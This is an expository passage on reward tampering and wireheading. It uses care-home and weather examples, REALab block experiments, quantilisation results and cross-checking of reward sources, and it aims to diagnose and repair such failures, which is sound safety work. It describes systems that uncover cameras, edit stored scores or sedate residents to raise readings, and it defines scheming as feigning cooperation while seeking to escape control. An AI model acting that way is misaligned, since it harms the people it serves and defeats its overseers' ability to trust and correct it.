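Systems with different goals can behave alike in training and differently once their circumstances change. One of Armstrong's readers described several versions of the weather system. Thicker air blocks more cosmic radiation, so a system trained to raise air pressure might instead have learned to protect the ground from radiation, and would later enclose the Earth in an iron shell. A system that had learned to raise the pressure near barometers would put all the barometers under a dome, and one that had learned to raise their readings might break them.

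A designer can use this by changing one link in the channel, holding the others as steady as she can, and watching what the system does. To find out whether the care-home system aims at the residents' happiness, the camera images or the stored number, she might run two tests. In the first, she covers the cameras for a week and has the staff send the system written reports of how the residents are. In the second, she leaves the cameras uncovered but connects the stored file to the scores from a different care home. She tells the system about the change in each test.

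| What the system aims at | Cameras covered, staff send reports | File connected to another home |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' happiness | Goes on arranging concerts | Goes on arranging concerts |
| Smiling faces in the images | Tries to uncover the cameras | Goes on producing smiles |
| The stored number | Tries to uncover the cameras | Tries to influence the other home |

The written reports are necessary because, without them, a system that cared about the residents would also have a reason to uncover the cameras, to find out how they are. The predictions also assume that the system plans well enough to act on its goal. A system that had only learned habits might keep arranging concerts in every case.

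The timing of an error can also help locate it. *REALab*, the simulated world described earlier, stores rewards as the distance between two blocks. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) explains that an agent corrupts only the next reward if it disturbs the offset block, but every reward from then on if it disturbs the base block. An experimenter who sees one strange reading followed by normal ones can guess that the offset block moved. In the care home, a photograph would raise the scores from one camera for as long as it hung there, while altered weights could raise the scores from all the cameras at once.

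Kumar and colleagues argued that avoiding tampering is no harder in their simulation, *REALab*, than in the real world. If so, tampering in the simulation is a useful warning, but its absence is weaker evidence, because the simulation offers fewer ways to tamper and the blocks are less involved in the agent's task than people are in real work. Kumar and colleagues considered adding meters that detect tampering, but noted that this would amount to assuming that human supervisors can always detect it if they try hard enough.

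A system may also behave well only because it has recognised the test. *Reward Function Design* uses "scheming" to mean pretending to cooperate while secretly looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm, even if no chance ever comes.

Sometimes two explanations fit every observation the system can make. In an example from the 2017 paper, an agent and a person move together between two places. Whenever the agent lets the person choose in the second place, it sees her choose to stay, yet half the time they end up in the first. She may prefer the second place but be unable to stay there reliably, or she may prefer the first and the agent is misperceiving her choice. If the agent thinks misperception is unlikely, it will stay in the second place permanently, which is almost the worst thing it could do if she prefers the first. Only information from outside the second place could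 correct the mistake.

### Choosing a repair

One of Armstrong's readers asked why wireheading should be distinguished from other failures. He thought the remedies were the same, either a reward that matches the real goal or several rewards with diminishing returns. The reply was that different failures may need different remedies. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* makes the distinction for this reason. It treats wireheading as a part of reward hacking, but one that calls for systems that can't gain control of their reward signals, while most present-day reward hacking calls for better reward functions.

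Some repairs work in much the same way whatever caused the failure. One is quantilisation, which Everitt and colleagues studied in 2017. The agent chooses at random among all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, rather than choosing the state with the highest. If the observed reward is accurate in most of these states, the agent will probably choose one where it is accurate, whatever corrupted the reward in the others. When at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and plenty are good, the agent's average regret is at most about 0.06.

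One experiment tested a quantilising agent against an ordinary learner on a grid of 25 tiles. A few goal tiles were worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. The ordinary learner found the corrupt tile and stayed there, so it observed an average reward of 0.92 while its true average was less than 0.01. The quantilising agent, with a threshold of 0.8, observed about the same reward but had a true average of 0.77, although its results varied a great deal from run to run.

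The method depends on how many of the high-scoring options are good. If the best ordinary afternoons in the care home score 0.75, then an agent that picks at random from everything above 0.8 may be picking mainly from drugs, photographs and edited files. The threshold would have to be lower, and to set it the designer would have to know roughly how high the agent can score without such tricks.

Cross-checking is another repair, and whether it works depends a good deal on the cause of the failure. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while in that state, so no other observation can contradict the reward it sees in a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues considered agents that can also learn about a state from elsewhere, such as from stories or a careful human evaluation in the laboratory. In their simplest case, there are two states, at most one of them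 is corrupt, and the agent observes both rewards from each state. If it observes 0 for the first state and 1 for the second from both, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise both states would have to be corrupt. An agent that saw only its current state's reward would still have three possible pairs of rewards to consider.

More generally, such an agent can learn the true rewards if it can check each one from a place known to be safe, or if the number of places it can check from is more than twice the number that could be corrupt. The care home's designer could compare the camera scores with interviews in a room the system doesn't control and with what visiting relatives say. If at most one of the three is corrupt, at least two will agree on the right answer.

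Comparing sources works well against a photograph placed over a lens, which affects only one source, but not against a mistake that all the sources share. If the classifier, the interviewers and the relatives all count politeness as happiness, they will agree and be wrong. Everitt and colleagues' result is about errors that depend on where the agent is when it receives the information, and they say that mistakes by the human evaluators probably need different assumptions. Disagreement among the sources therefore suggests tampering or a broken instrument, but agreement doesn't rule out a bad definition.

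Before making a repair, the designer can ask whether it would have prevented the failure she found. Better locks on the cameras and the file wouldn't have prevented the sedation. A definition that excluded drugged smiles would have, provided that the system couldn't edit it. If the system had been overwriting the file instead, changing the definition would have made no difference, because the system would have overwritten the new definition's output too. The designer needs to know which link the system changed and whether it could have changed the one she is about to repair, but she doesn't need to decide whether the sedation was wireheading.
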